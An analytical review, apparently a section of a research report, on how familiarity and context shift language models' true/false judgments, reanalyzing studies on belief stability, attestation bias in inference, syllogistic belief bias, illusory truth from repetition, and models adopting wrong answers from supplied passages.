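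The January version gives raw counts. Its 16 models made 10,000 judgments of true city statements, or 625 per model. At baseline, they accepted 6,132. They retracted 3,629 of these (59%) with the invented context and 2,611 (43%) with the fictional one. Of the 3,868 true statements not accepted at baseline, the models newly accepted 567 (15%) with the invented context and 1,160 (30%) with the fictional one.

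The same calculation for the other two subjects gives the following rates, all from the January counts and with the full fictional set.

| | Accepted at baseline | Retracted, invented | Retracted, fictional | Gained, invented | Gained, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 6,132 of 10,000 | 59% | 43% | 15% | 30% |
| Medical indications | 4,491 of 10,896 | 66% | 60% | 13% | 30% |
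| Word definitions | 3,995 of 9,888 | 53% | 45% | 28% | 27% |

In medicine, the retraction rates for the two contexts differ by only six percentage points. When the fictional context contains only statements that are correct in their story, the models retract 62% of the medical truths, which narrows the difference to four points. The contexts differ more in gains, which are more than twice as frequent with the fictional context as with the invented one.

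The January version divided retractions by all the true statements, including those the models had never accepted. By that measure, cities seemed the least stable subject, with 36% retracted after the invented context, and word definitions the most stable, with 21%. Dies and colleagues recognized that this measure partly depends on how many truths a model initially accepts, because a model can't retract what it never accepted. Dividing by only the accepted truths makes medicine the least stable subject.

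The ordering broadly holds across the larger set of models in the current version. Dies and colleagues report that invented statements "frequently" cause the most retractions of the five conditions, so there may be exceptions.

### Which truths the models gave up

To find out what the retracted truths had in common, Dies and colleagues grouped those with similar activations, separately for each model and subject. They then asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to describe how each group differed from similar statements that the model being studied had kept. They told Claude to look at the nouns rather than the template, and to say if there was no clear pattern. The researchers then merged similar descriptions by hand. The recurring kinds included the following.

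| Subject | Kind of statement | Example | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | Name shared with a better-known place | Lima, in Ohio | 7 |
| City locations | Rare or unfamiliar place | Elixku, in China | 6 |
| Medical indications | Treatment that is nearly correct | Morphine and colic | 12 |
| Medical indications | Broad condition instead of a specific one | Doxycycline and bacterial infections | 9 |
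| Word definitions | Rare or archaic word | "Rooftree" | 19 |
| Word definitions | Technical term | "Pseudomonas" | 18 |

Rare words and obscure towns recur among the retracted statements, which suggests that the familiarity of the judged statement matters as well as that of its surroundings. However, the method only identifies recurring themes. It doesn't compare the retraction rates for rare and common words, which would be a more direct test.

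Some of the other themes contain ambiguous statements. One group classifies a violin as a string, and another classifies a marksman as a shot. Both make sense if "string" means a stringed instrument and "shot" means someone who shoots, but a reader who knows what violins and marksmen are could reasonably reject either. When a model stops accepting such a statement, it may just be interpreting the word differently.

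### Lost beliefs or reluctance to say "true"

The retraction rate depends only on true statements, so a high rate could mean either that the model has become worse at telling true statements from false ones or that it has become less likely to answer "true" overall. The word "belief" makes this easy to miss, because losing a belief sounds like losing knowledge, while the experiment only measures changes in the model's answers.

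The expansions give a little evidence on whether the invented context merely scrambled a model's answers. If it did, it should have produced more changes in both directions than the fictional context. For cities and medicine, it produced more losses but only about half as many gains, so the answers moved away from "true" rather than being scrambled. For word definitions, both losses and gains were slightly more frequent with the invented context, which looks more like scrambling.

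A general move away from "true" could still reflect a lower readiness to say "true", a poorer ability to tell true statements from false ones, or both. The themes among the retracted statements don't distinguish between these explanations, because a model probably accepts statements involving rare words, obscure towns or awkward definitions by only a small margin. A slightly higher threshold for saying "true" would therefore affect them first, while the model would still accept that Paris is in France.

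A comparison of base and chat models in the January version provides weak evidence for reluctance. In the prompt experiments, chat models tended to make more retractions, and base models more expansions. Developers often train chat models to avoid asserting things they are unsure of, so a page of unverifiable statements might make these models more cautious. But the two groups also differ in many other ways.

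The option "neither" also makes retractions harder to interpret. A model that answers "false" to "The city of Surat is located in India" contradicts its earlier answer. One that answers "neither" withholds judgment, possibly because 100 statements about unreal places led it to treat the whole exercise as fictional. Reporting the two answers separately would show how many retractions are denials. Reporting the probabilities would also help, because a drop in the probability of "true" from 51% to 49% may change the answer even though little has changed inside the model.

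### How reliable the answers are to begin with

Retraction rates also depend on how consistently a model answers. If its answers vary with irrelevant details of the prompt, it will accept many true statements the first time but not the second, whatever the context contains.

The medical counts suggest that this problem is serious. After the fictional context, the models accepted 40% of the truths that they had accepted at baseline and 30% of those that they hadn't. A model's first answer therefore does little to predict its second. Even the ten-point difference may arise partly because some models answer "true" more often than others in both conditions. The 60% retraction rate in medicine thus mostly reflects answers that were never firm.

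The low acceptance at baseline is consistent with this. The models accepted 61% of the true city statements and only about 40% of the true medical and word statements, where guessing among the three options would yield 33%. A probe on the activations of the same 16 models accepted about 94% of the true city statements, so the models may carry more information about the statements than their answers show. One possible reason for the low acceptance is that the models ignore the word "not". A model that did so would accept most truths like "Surat is in India" and reject most truths like "Surat is not in Peru", so it would accept about 50% of the truths overall.

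Unreliable answers do not by themselves explain why the invented context causes more retractions than the fictional one, since random variation should affect both conditions about equally. But they make the absolute rates hard to interpret. A useful control would repeat the baseline with 100 unrelated true statements in the prompt. If the typical model then stopped accepting 15% of the city truths it had accepted before, a long context alone would account for that 15%. The rate of 0.17 for statements that are correct in their story would be barely above this control, while the rate of 0.51 for invented statements would still be well above it.

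### Other differences between fictional and invented contexts

Many of the fictional cities are set in real places, so the fictional context mentions Rhode Island and the Pacific Ocean, whereas the invented context contains only names like Jamoates. The fictional context is therefore more similar to the statements the model has to judge, and it indicates that the task involves real geography. That might keep a model answering "true" to real locations even if Bikini Bottom had never appeared in its training data.

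Fictional word definitions have a similar advantage. "Snozzberry is a type of a berry" defines its word in ordinary English, so a reader who doesn't know Dahl can still make sense of it, whereas "Dostab is a scencer" defines one made-up word with another. In medicine, the diseases in the fictional statements are often made up as well, and the difference between the contexts is small. This would be expected if known words in the context matter, but also if familiarity matters, since by the object-probability measure the fictional drug statements are not much more familiar than the invented ones.

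Statements such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Rhode Island" would distinguish between these explanations, because they combine an unfamiliar city with a known place. If they caused as many retractions as Norminsk in Jamoates, the real place names would not be responsible for the difference. If they caused as few retractions as Quahog in Rhode Island, the city's familiarity would matter little.

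A model may also keep more of its answers after fictional statements than after invented ones because it recognizes the fiction and disregards it. Familiarity would still matter, since a model can only recognize fiction it has seen in training. One could test this by presenting the invented statements as excerpts from a fantasy novel. If the retraction rate then fell to the level seen with fictional statements, recognition would be enough to explain the difference.

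Some of the fiction is also obscure. Dahl's Gobblefunk can account for only a small part of the word set, because the source list has 103 words and the set has 1,224 statements without "not". Most of the rest presumably concerns Dothraki and Na'vi, languages invented for *Game of Thrones* and *Avatar*. Those works are famous, but few people write about Dothraki nouns or the diseases in the Lambshead guide.

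If this objection is right and many fictional statements are nearly as unfamiliar as the invented ones, the experiment should understate the effect of familiarity, and the effect on word definitions would be larger than the measured difference. Yet a median of 0.34 against 0.49 or 0.67 is a wide gap for two sets that a model may barely have seen in training. It may be more plausible that something else contributes, such as the plain English in the definitions. Splitting the fictional words by source would help to test this. If familiarity makes the model less likely to retract its answers, contexts with Dahl's words should cause fewer retractions than contexts with Dothraki ones.

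Contradictions within the context could matter too. Dies and colleagues wrote the statements in both affirmative and negated forms. A context drawn from the full fictional set might therefore include both the statement that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific and its negation, whereas the statements that are correct in their story are consistent with each other. This may partly explain why the consistent set causes fewer retractions for cities, 0.17 against 0.27. The invented sets have no consistent version, since Norminsk, for example, has no location in any story, so the full fictional set is the fairer comparison for them.

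### What the controls rule out

The names in the second invented set follow the letter patterns of the fictional names, but invented statements still cause more retractions than fictional ones, for both cities and words. The lower rates for fiction are therefore not due to how fictional names are spelled.

But the two invented sets also differ from each other for word definitions. Their medians are 0.49 and 0.67, although they are equally unfamiliar by the object-probability measure. This 0.18 difference is larger than the 0.15 difference between the lower invented median and the full fictional set, so something besides exposure can change the retraction rate by as much as the effect the experiment is meant to show. For cities, the two invented medians are almost identical, so the case for a real difference between invented and fictional contexts is much stronger.

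Dies and colleagues also reduced the context from 100 statements to 50 and to 20, and for the shorter contexts they repeated the comparison with an alternative baseline. The order of the conditions remained largely the same, so the effect does not depend on very long contexts or on one choice of baseline. These checks do not test whether the invented statements made the models reluctant to say "true", because 20 such statements could make a model as cautious as 100 could. The fictional statements also still contained real place names.

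Together, the prompt results are good evidence that invented contexts disturb these models' answers about cities more than fictional contexts do. The evidence is weaker for word definitions, and the January counts for medicine show only a small difference. A reasonable hypothesis is that familiarity causes these differences, but the contexts differ in too many other ways for the experiment to confirm it.

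### When giving up an answer is reasonable

P-StaT treats a retraction, meaning a move from "true" to "neither", as a failure, because statements about the invented Norminsk have no bearing on Surat. That seems right for a city as large as Surat, but it is less clear for a place like Elixku, whose name may be so rare in the training data that the model can't easily distinguish it from an invented one. If the prompt has just presented 100 plausible names that were absent from the training data, another unfamiliar name is more likely to be made up too. Retraction may then be a sensible response to the evidence.

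In the follow-up study, which uses the same true, false and original invented statements but no fictional ones, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad note that a model should sometimes revise its answers, for instance when new information exposes an error. They add that a wrong answer that withstands all counterevidence is stable but not reliable, so they regard stability as a description of a model, not as a score to maximize.

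Leitgeb's condition may apply differently to the two contexts because it requires a belief to survive only statements that the believer doesn't already disbelieve. A model that knows Bikini Bottom as a television setting may disbelieve that such a city exists in the real Pacific, in which case the condition doesn't apply to that statement. The model has no such reason to disbelieve the statement about Norminsk, which it has never encountered. Fewer retractions after fictional statements would then show that the model had rejected the context rather than that its beliefs had survived it.

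### What false statements would add

The most informative missing test is to have the models judge false statements in the same contexts. In the January figures for cities, the models overall accepted 61% of the true statements at baseline, 47% with the fictional context and 31% with the invented one. Suppose they also accepted 20% of the false statements at baseline. With this made-up figure, we can work out two contrasting predictions for the test's results.

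| | True accepted | False accepted, if only readiness falls | d′ | False accepted, if readiness stays the same | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61% | 20% | 1.13 | 20% | 1.13 |
| Fictional context | 47% | 11% | 1.13 | 20% | 0.76 |
| Invented context | 31% | 5% | 1.13 | 20% | 0.34 |

In the first case, the models accept fewer statements overall. They reject many truths and most of the falsehoods that they used to accept, and discrimination stays at 1.13. In the second, they still accept a fifth of the falsehoods but stop accepting half of the truths, and discrimination falls by more than two thirds. The retraction and expansion rates could be the same in both cases.

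If the models accepted more falsehoods with the fictional context than at baseline, the lower retraction rate with fiction would be weaker evidence of stability. A model given 100 statements from cartoons and comics as true might treat "true" as a loose label in that prompt, and then accept real truths and real falsehoods alike. Both the smaller number of retractions and the 30% of city truths gained with the fictional context would fit that explanation.

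Such a test would need to calculate d′ separately for each model, because some models answer "true" much more readily than others, and pooling their answers can make discrimination seem worse than it is in any of them. It would also need to separate "false" answers from "neither" answers, since a model that answers "neither" to every statement about a city has changed differently from one that has begun to confuse India with the Dominican Republic. The existing data include 2,732 false statements about cities, in the same template as the true ones.

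## Familiar conclusions and repeated claims

Dies and colleagues varied the text around a claim and kept the claim the same. Researchers have used two other designs to test whether models accept a claim more readily when the claim itself is familiar. In one, a model judges whether a conclusion follows from a premise, a judgment that should not depend on whether the model has seen the conclusion before. In the other, researchers repeat a statement inside a prompt and check whether the model rates it as truer.

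### Conclusions that do not follow

In natural language inference, a model decides whether one statement, the premise, entails another, the conclusion. For example, "George Bush was the governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas". McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, gave this task to LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, three of the largest models of the time. In their main dataset, the premise and the conclusion mention the same two things and differ only in the verb phrase. The inferences hold in only one direction. For example, defeating a team entails playing it, but not the reverse.

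A model could do well on such pairs from memory if the conclusions that follow are also well-known facts. McKenna and colleagues therefore replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one that could apply to the same kinds of things. For example, "George Bush was the governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas". The conclusion was as familiar as before but usually no longer followed from the premise, so nearly every "yes" was an error. A manual check found that 9.6% of the new pairs were valid inferences.

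They also asked each model whether each conclusion, on its own, was true, false or unknown, and counted the conclusion as attested if the model answered "true". With random premises, GPT-3.5 affirmed 41.3% of the attested conclusions and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias. LLaMA and PaLM had completed only the first stage of training, so later training as an assistant can't have caused the bias.

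An instruction to ignore whether the statements were true made little difference. GPT-3.5's two rates fell to 39.0% and 17.6%, which left their ratio at 2.2. The model answered "yes" slightly less often overall, but it relied on the conclusion as much as before.

GPT-3.5's answers still depended on the premises as well as on whether the conclusions were attested. It affirmed 77.6% of the attested conclusions when they were paired with their original premises, many of which do entail them, compared with 41.3% when the premises were random.

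This addition could still lower scores a lot. McKenna and colleagues divided the original pairs according to whether attestation pointed to the right answer. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the pairs where it did and 10.8 on the pairs where it did not. LLaMA fell from 65.5 to 8.1 and PaLM from 79.1 to 31.5. In the harder pairs, every conclusion that follows from its premise is unattested and every conclusion that doesn't follow is attested, so a score near zero means that the effect of attestation roughly cancelled whatever the model had gathered from the premise.

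### Swapping the names

McKenna and colleagues also changed the names in each pair while preserving the logic. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference remains valid if India and rice are replaced with "location X" and "food Y", Sloterdijk and oatmeal cookies, or Helsinki and Granny Smith apples. The new conclusions are unlikely to occur in any training data. The table gives the share of valid inferences that each model accepted.

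| Names in the pair | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4% | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Placeholders ("location X") | 66.9% | 75.7% | 50.8% |
| Rare names | 63.8% | 66.5% | 58.7% |
| Common names | 53.7% | 55.3% | 52.4% |

All three models accepted fewer valid inferences without the original names. With common names, they also accepted fewer invalid ones. Since half the pairs are valid, the reported precision (the share of "yes" answers that were right) implies that GPT-3.5 accepted about 56% of the invalid inferences with the original names and 25% with common ones. Its discrimination (d′) fell from about 1.3 to 0.8, while its threshold for saying "yes" rose by about one standard deviation. The model therefore changed mostly by becoming less ready to say "yes", though it also became worse at telling valid inferences from invalid ones.

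Common names caused more losses than rare ones in every model. McKenna and colleagues conclude that the more a model has read about something, the less able it is to draw new inferences about it. A simpler explanation is that a model may have learned enough about Helsinki to judge it unlikely that the city exports Granny Smith apples, but has no such basis for rejecting a claim about Sloterdijk and oatmeal cookies. If so, a familiar name makes a model less likely to accept a new claim because the model can recognize the claim as false. We would expect the opposite if models simply treated familiar material as true.

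### Seen or believed

The main weakness of these experiments is that McKenna and colleagues measured attestation by asking the model, which does not separate what appeared in training from what the model accepts as true. A model can accept a conclusion that never appeared in training because the conclusion fits other things the model has learned, and it can reject one that appeared thousands of times. For example, "The moon landing was a hoax" would probably count as unattested, along with a statement about Norminsk. The ratios of about two therefore show that models more readily affirm conclusions they already accept, whether or not they accept them because of exposure.

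Later work from the same group describes the bias in nearly these terms. According to Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, models use the conclusion's truth outside the context as a stand-in for whether it follows from the premise. This is a claim about belief, and it would apply equally to a true statement that was not in the model's training data.

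McKenna and colleagues checked whether their groups depended on one model's quirks by having the three models vote on which conclusions were attested, and the large gaps in performance remained. But models trained on similar text can agree either because they all saw a conclusion in training or because they all judge it true, and the vote doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

A better test would use a model with open training data, such as OLMo, so that researchers could count the documents that assert each conclusion. They could then compare conclusions that the model accepts with equal confidence but that appear in the data at very different rates. If the model still made more false affirmations for the more frequent conclusions, exposure would have an effect beyond that of belief.

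McKenna and colleagues also compared how common the verb phrases in the premise and conclusion were, using Google's counts of words and phrases in published text rather than asking the model. To keep memories of particular facts from affecting the results, they used random premises and replaced the names with placeholders. LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were respectively 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly affirm a conclusion when its verb phrase was more common than the premise's.

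This is better evidence that exposure has an effect, but it concerns the familiarity of phrases, not claims. The tendency is also partly justified, because words with general meanings tend to be more common than specific ones, and valid inferences often go from the specific to the general, as from "whispers to" to "talks to".

### Believable conclusions in logic problems

Experiments with syllogisms vary how believable the conclusion is, without treating believability as a measure of exposure. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, and is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is valid, although its conclusion is false. Evans, Barston and Pollard showed in 1983 that people often accept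 invalid syllogisms with plausible conclusions. McKenna and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Dasgupta and colleagues that found a similar effect of content in language models and compared it to the human one.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the effect in ten newer models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Their 1,280 syllogisms cover all 64 combinations of premise types. Half have factually true conclusions, such as "Some dogs are canines", and half have false ones, such as "Some dogs are cats". When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer immediately, it gave these results.

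| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments accepted | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid arguments accepted | 32.5% | 2% |

An implausible conclusion reduced the model's accuracy on valid arguments by 39.1 percentage points, and a plausible one reduced its accuracy on invalid arguments by 30.5. Bertolazzi and colleagues call the average of the two, 34.8 points, the content effect. In signal detection terms, most of this effect is a change in how readily the model answers "valid". Counting half an error in place of the perfect score gives a d′, the measure of how well the model distinguishes valid from invalid arguments, of about 2.9 for plausible conclusions and 2.3 for implausible ones, but the threshold for answering "valid" differs by about 1.9 standard deviations. In Qwen3-14B, which had a content effect of 21.3 points, d′ and the threshold both differed by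 about 1.1, so that model was also clearly worse at distinguishing valid from invalid arguments when their conclusions were implausible.

"Some dogs are canines" is obviously true, but hardly anyone has a reason to write it. A sentence's believability can therefore influence a model that has rarely seen the sentence. This is another reason to suspect that McKenna and colleagues' results are at least partly about belief. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest a different role for the training data. Most valid arguments that people write also have true premises, so a model has few chances to learn that an argument can be valid when its content is false. This explanation depends on how often validity and truth occur together, not on how often the particular conclusion appears.

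### Newer models and possible remedies

Reasoning step by step before answering greatly reduced the content effect in Bertolazzi and colleagues' experiments. The effect fell from 34.8 to 9.6 points in Qwen2.5-32B and from 21.3 to 1.4 in Qwen3-14B, and the other models showed the same tendency. The researchers also reduced it without extra reasoning by adding to the model's activations a fixed set of numbers chosen to separate validity from plausibility. This lowered the effect in Qwen2.5-32B to 7.2 points with no loss of accuracy.

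*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) is less encouraging about step-by-step answers, describing cases in which the written reasoning merely justifies the believable answer. In one, a model answered that "No birds are cows" followed from premises that did not support it, apparently because the statement is obviously true. Answers were limited to 512 tokens, which may be too short for models that normally reason at length. Both findings can be right, since step-by-step reasoning can remove most errors and still sometimes produce invalid arguments that look logical.

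*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) compared 14 models by subtracting each model's accuracy on problems where logic and belief conflict from its accuracy on problems where they agree. The difference was about one point for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B, but 46.9 points for the most affected model. Qwen3-Next Thinking still showed a difference of 28 points, even though it was trained to reason at length.

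These figures reflect the familiarity of the words as well as the believability of the conclusions. Half of the 160 syllogisms contain nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and Poddar and colleagues count their conclusions as unbelievable. A model that rejects most of these arguments because the words are strange will mostly be right about the invalid ones, which count as cases where logic and belief agree, and wrong about the valid ones, which count as conflicts. It will appear to have a belief bias even though it is reacting to unfamiliar words. Separate scores for the ordinary and nonsense versions would show how much of the 28 points comes from each.

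Small models still had the problem in 2026, when a research competition called SemEval included a task on it. Entrants judged 960 syllogisms in which validity and believability were balanced. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a large content effect in a version of Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters. Its solution is to have the model translate each syllogism into a logical formula, which a separate program then checks. Because the program checks only logical form, believability can affect only the translation. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reduced the effect by training small models on a mixture of ordinary language and logical notation.

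Small differences in the competition's rankings mean little. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, the score is

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

If the content effect is measured in percentage points, a system with 95% accuracy scores 95 with no content effect but only 56 with a one-point effect. The answers to just a few problems can produce an effect of that size. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* also warns that the score can penalize a good system too heavily.

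Attestation bias also still appears in newer models. In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-premise test with four open models, including a small one derived from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They measured the bias by subtracting the rate at which a model affirmed unattested conclusions from the rate for attested ones. They then tried to reduce it with prompts that included step-by-step explanations, and with extra training on pairs such as "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" and "Steve Jobs died in London". Both statements are false, but the second follows from the first, so a model can't learn the right answer by checking the conclusion against its memory.

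| Attestation bias, in percentage points | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | After extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

Step-by-step prompts reduced the bias but made the models worse at inference overall. On pairs with rare names swapped in, the prompts lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 61.8 to 53.7 out of 100, whereas the extra training raised it to 71.3. The study again used the model's own judgment to measure attestation, so a smaller bias means that the model relied less on what it judged true, not necessarily less on what it had seen in training.

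In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) investigated a side effect of the extra training. They divided test pairs by whether the relative frequency of the two verbs pointed to the right answer. The training raised Llama-3-8B's score from 74.0 to 85.2 on pairs where it did, but only from 61.7 to 62.5 on pairs where it pointed to the wrong answer. On the second group, Mistral-7B also improved slightly, while the other two models got slightly worse.

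This happened because verb frequency in the training pairs was correlated with the correct answer. When the conclusion followed, its verb was on average almost six times as common as the premise's verb. When it did not follow, the premise's verb was more than three times as common as the conclusion's. A model could therefore answer many of the pairs correctly by choosing "yes" whenever the conclusion had the more common verb. The training made the models depend less on remembered facts and more on word frequency.

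The newer results suggest that a capable model with time to reason can be largely unaffected by whether a conclusion is believable. They provide less evidence about exposure, because the attestation tests still mix belief with exposure and use models that are far from the strongest available.

### Repeating a statement in a prompt

Researchers can control exactly how often a statement is repeated within a prompt. In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) adapted the human experiments on illusory truth for text-davinci-003, the model that McKenna and colleagues call GPT-3.5. They wrote 100 new statements, such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome" and "Mark Chapman assassinated JFK". The model first rated 32 statements for truth, interest, sentiment or importance on a scale from 1 to 6. It then rated a second set of 32, half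 of which it had already rated. They ran this procedure 1,000 times with the model and once with each of 1,000 people.

The model keeps no memory between prompts, so the first round could not affect the second on its own. Griffin and colleagues therefore began the second prompt with a list of the statements from the first round and the model's ratings of them.

The model gave a statement a higher truth rating if it had previously rated that statement for something other than truth. For a statement in the middle of the scale, the estimated rise was 0.54 points, compared with 0.26 in people. The other three ratings did not rise significantly in either group. Truth ratings also stayed the same if the first rating had been for truth. For the model, this may be because its earlier truth rating was in the prompt and it could repeat the number.

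Ratings rose more for statements that the model initially rated as less true. According to the fitted line, a statement that started at 2 gained about 0.8 points, while one that started at 5 gained less than 0.3. The model's initial ratings could be badly wrong. The model gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average of 6.0, meaning definitely true, while people gave it 2.0.

Bouleimen and colleagues used the same 100 statements in their simulated social media feeds. The full set isn't online, but Griffin and colleagues' paper quotes more than a dozen of the statements. Each run had five feeds of four posts. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. The model played a user who could comment on a post, share it or ignore it. It then rated the repeated statement and three new ones, from 1 to 7, for one of the four qualities.

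The study covered the small models Gemma-3-4b, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5-nano. They produced 336,000 ratings in total, with ten different sets of feeds for each statement, three repeats of each run and, for the open models, two randomness settings. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

| | Truth | Importance | Sentiment | Interest |
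|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

### Why truth ratings alone are not enough

Repetition raised Gemma's and Qwen's truth ratings by almost the same amount, so the difference between the models shows only in their ratings of importance, sentiment and interest. These additional ratings help distinguish an effect specific to truth ratings from a mere-exposure effect, which would raise every rating.

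Bouleimen and colleagues interpret the table as showing four patterns. They attribute an illusory truth effect to Gemma, because its truth ratings rose most, and a mere exposure effect to Qwen, because its ratings rose on every scale and importance rose most. GPT-5-nano shows no effect on truth ratings and rates repeated statements as slightly less interesting. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly, while its ratings on the other three scales fell.

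This classification depends partly on how one compares the scales. Subtracting the average change on the other three scales from the change in truth gives about 0.5 for Gemma, 0.3 for both Qwen and Llama, and 0.1 for GPT-5-nano. By that measure, Qwen also has a truth-specific effect. Neither method is clearly right, because nobody knows whether a point of importance is equivalent to a point of truth. Qwen's full-point rise in truth ratings matters for misinformation whether or not the model also rates repeated statements as more important.

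Llama's rise of 0.10 is less certain than it would be if the ratings were all independent. The models gave nearly identical ratings when Bouleimen and colleagues repeated a run, so the three repeats add little information. If each set of three counts as one observation, the t-statistic for Llama's rise falls from 3.5 to about 2, which is borderline. The effects in Gemma and Qwen are large enough to remain clearly significant after this correction. The particular posts in the feeds accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, as much as the differences between the statements themselves.

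In Gemma, repetition also seems to blur the distinction between statements the model rates as true and those it rates as false. At one of the two randomness settings, the fitted line predicts that a statement rated 2 when new would rise to 3.6 after repetition, while one rated 6 would rise only to about 6.1, shrinking the gap from 4 points to about 2.5. This suggests weaker discrimination as well as a greater tendency to rate statements as true. Highly rated statements have little room to rise on the scale, but leaving out those with an average rating above 6 hardly changed the results. Because the analysis starts from the model's own ratings, it doesn't establish whether Gemma became worse at telling statements that are actually true from false ones, which separate results for the two groups would show.

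The feed design also leaves unclear which aspect of the repetition causes the rise. The model's own comments and decisions to share a post stay in the prompt, so it may rate a statement as true to be consistent with having shared it. Showing the model the feeds without having it react would test this. Bouleimen and colleagues also compare statements shown five times only with statements that were not shown. If the final rating included some of the posts that were shown once, it would reveal whether the number of repetitions matters or a single appearance is enough.

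### Why a prompt cannot stand in for training

Repeating a statement, whether in training or in a prompt, can make it easier for a model to predict. In training, each occurrence slightly changes the model's parameters. These changes blend with the effects of the rest of the data and carry over to every later conversation, but the model has no list of where the statement appeared or who made it. In a prompt, the earlier occurrences remain available word for word, along with the surrounding posts and the model's responses, but they influence only that conversation.

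A model can therefore treat repetition in a prompt as information about the situation. The same post in five consecutive feeds might be spam, which could explain why GPT-5-nano rated repeated statements as less interesting. That rating is weak evidence of how the model treats a claim that appeared ten thousand times in its training data. Likewise, Gemma's one-point rise could depend entirely on having the earlier posts in its context.

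Griffin and colleagues considered making statements familiar through extra training, but decided against it because it seemed more like learning facts at school than like the human experiments on illusory truth. That was reasonable for their purpose, but this report is about familiarity from training, which is much closer to learning at school.

An experiment could combine exposure in training with exposure in the prompt by taking true and false statements whose counts in open training data are known and repeating half of them in the prompt. If repetition raised the truth ratings of rare statements but not of common ones, the two kinds of exposure might be partly interchangeable. If it raised both equally, they would more likely act separately. The rare and common statements would need similar starting ratings, because common statements that already score close to the maximum of 7 have little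 room to rise.

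## Contradicting what a model already believes

Repeating a claim puts mild pressure on a model. A document or a user can also contradict the model's answer outright. In Dies and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, models retracted answers that nothing in the prompt disputed. If exposure makes beliefs firmer, models should keep their answers about famous people and places more often than their answers about obscure ones. But keeping an answer is good only when the contradiction is false, and many studies use only false contradictions.

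### Measuring the pull of a document

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, compared the probabilities a model gave to possible answers with and without an added sentence, such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz." They define the persuasion score of a context c for a question q as

ψ(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)], summed over the possible answers a.

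The score is zero if the context changes nothing. Suppose a model gives Ljubljana 90% and Oz 10%, and the added sentence moves both to 50%. Using natural logarithms, the score is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The average of this score over many contexts is the question's susceptibility score, which measures how easily text of any kind changes the model's answers about a particular name.

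Du and colleagues calculated these scores for 122 kinds of question, each with 50 real and 50 invented names. They used Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. In the version with 6.9 billion parameters, real names were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 kinds of question when asked as open questions, and for 61 when asked as yes-or-no questions. The smallest model showed no such difference. They also counted how often each name appeared within 50 words of its answer in the training data. Names that did so more often tended to be less susceptible, with a rank correlation of −0.23.

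The comparison between real and invented names is weaker evidence than it seems. A model has no existing answer about Udo König, a name made up for the experiment, so a sentence about him supplies an answer instead of replacing one. The score also counts changes in any direction, so a context that raises the probability of Ljubljana from 50% to 90% scores 0.37 even though it supports the correct answer. The correlation with training counts avoids the first problem, but those counts explain only about 5% of the variation in rank.

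For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, each with a passage containing the answer. They then altered the answer in the passage by varying amounts. One passage said that Ivan Rybovalov was born in Simferopol. GPT-4o accepted the altered answer when the birthplace was changed to Sevastopol, but not when it was changed to "Simpsonsopolis".

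When GPT-4o had answered correctly on its own and the passage was wrong, it adopted the wrong answer 61% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus. When only the passage was correct, both models adopted its answer about 90% of the time. If we treat these rates like acceptances of false and true statements, d′ is about 1.0 for GPT-4o and 1.8 for Claude Opus, so Claude Opus was more selective about which passages it followed, not just less willing to follow them. Some of that selectivity may come from its confidence in its own answers rather than from assessing the passage.

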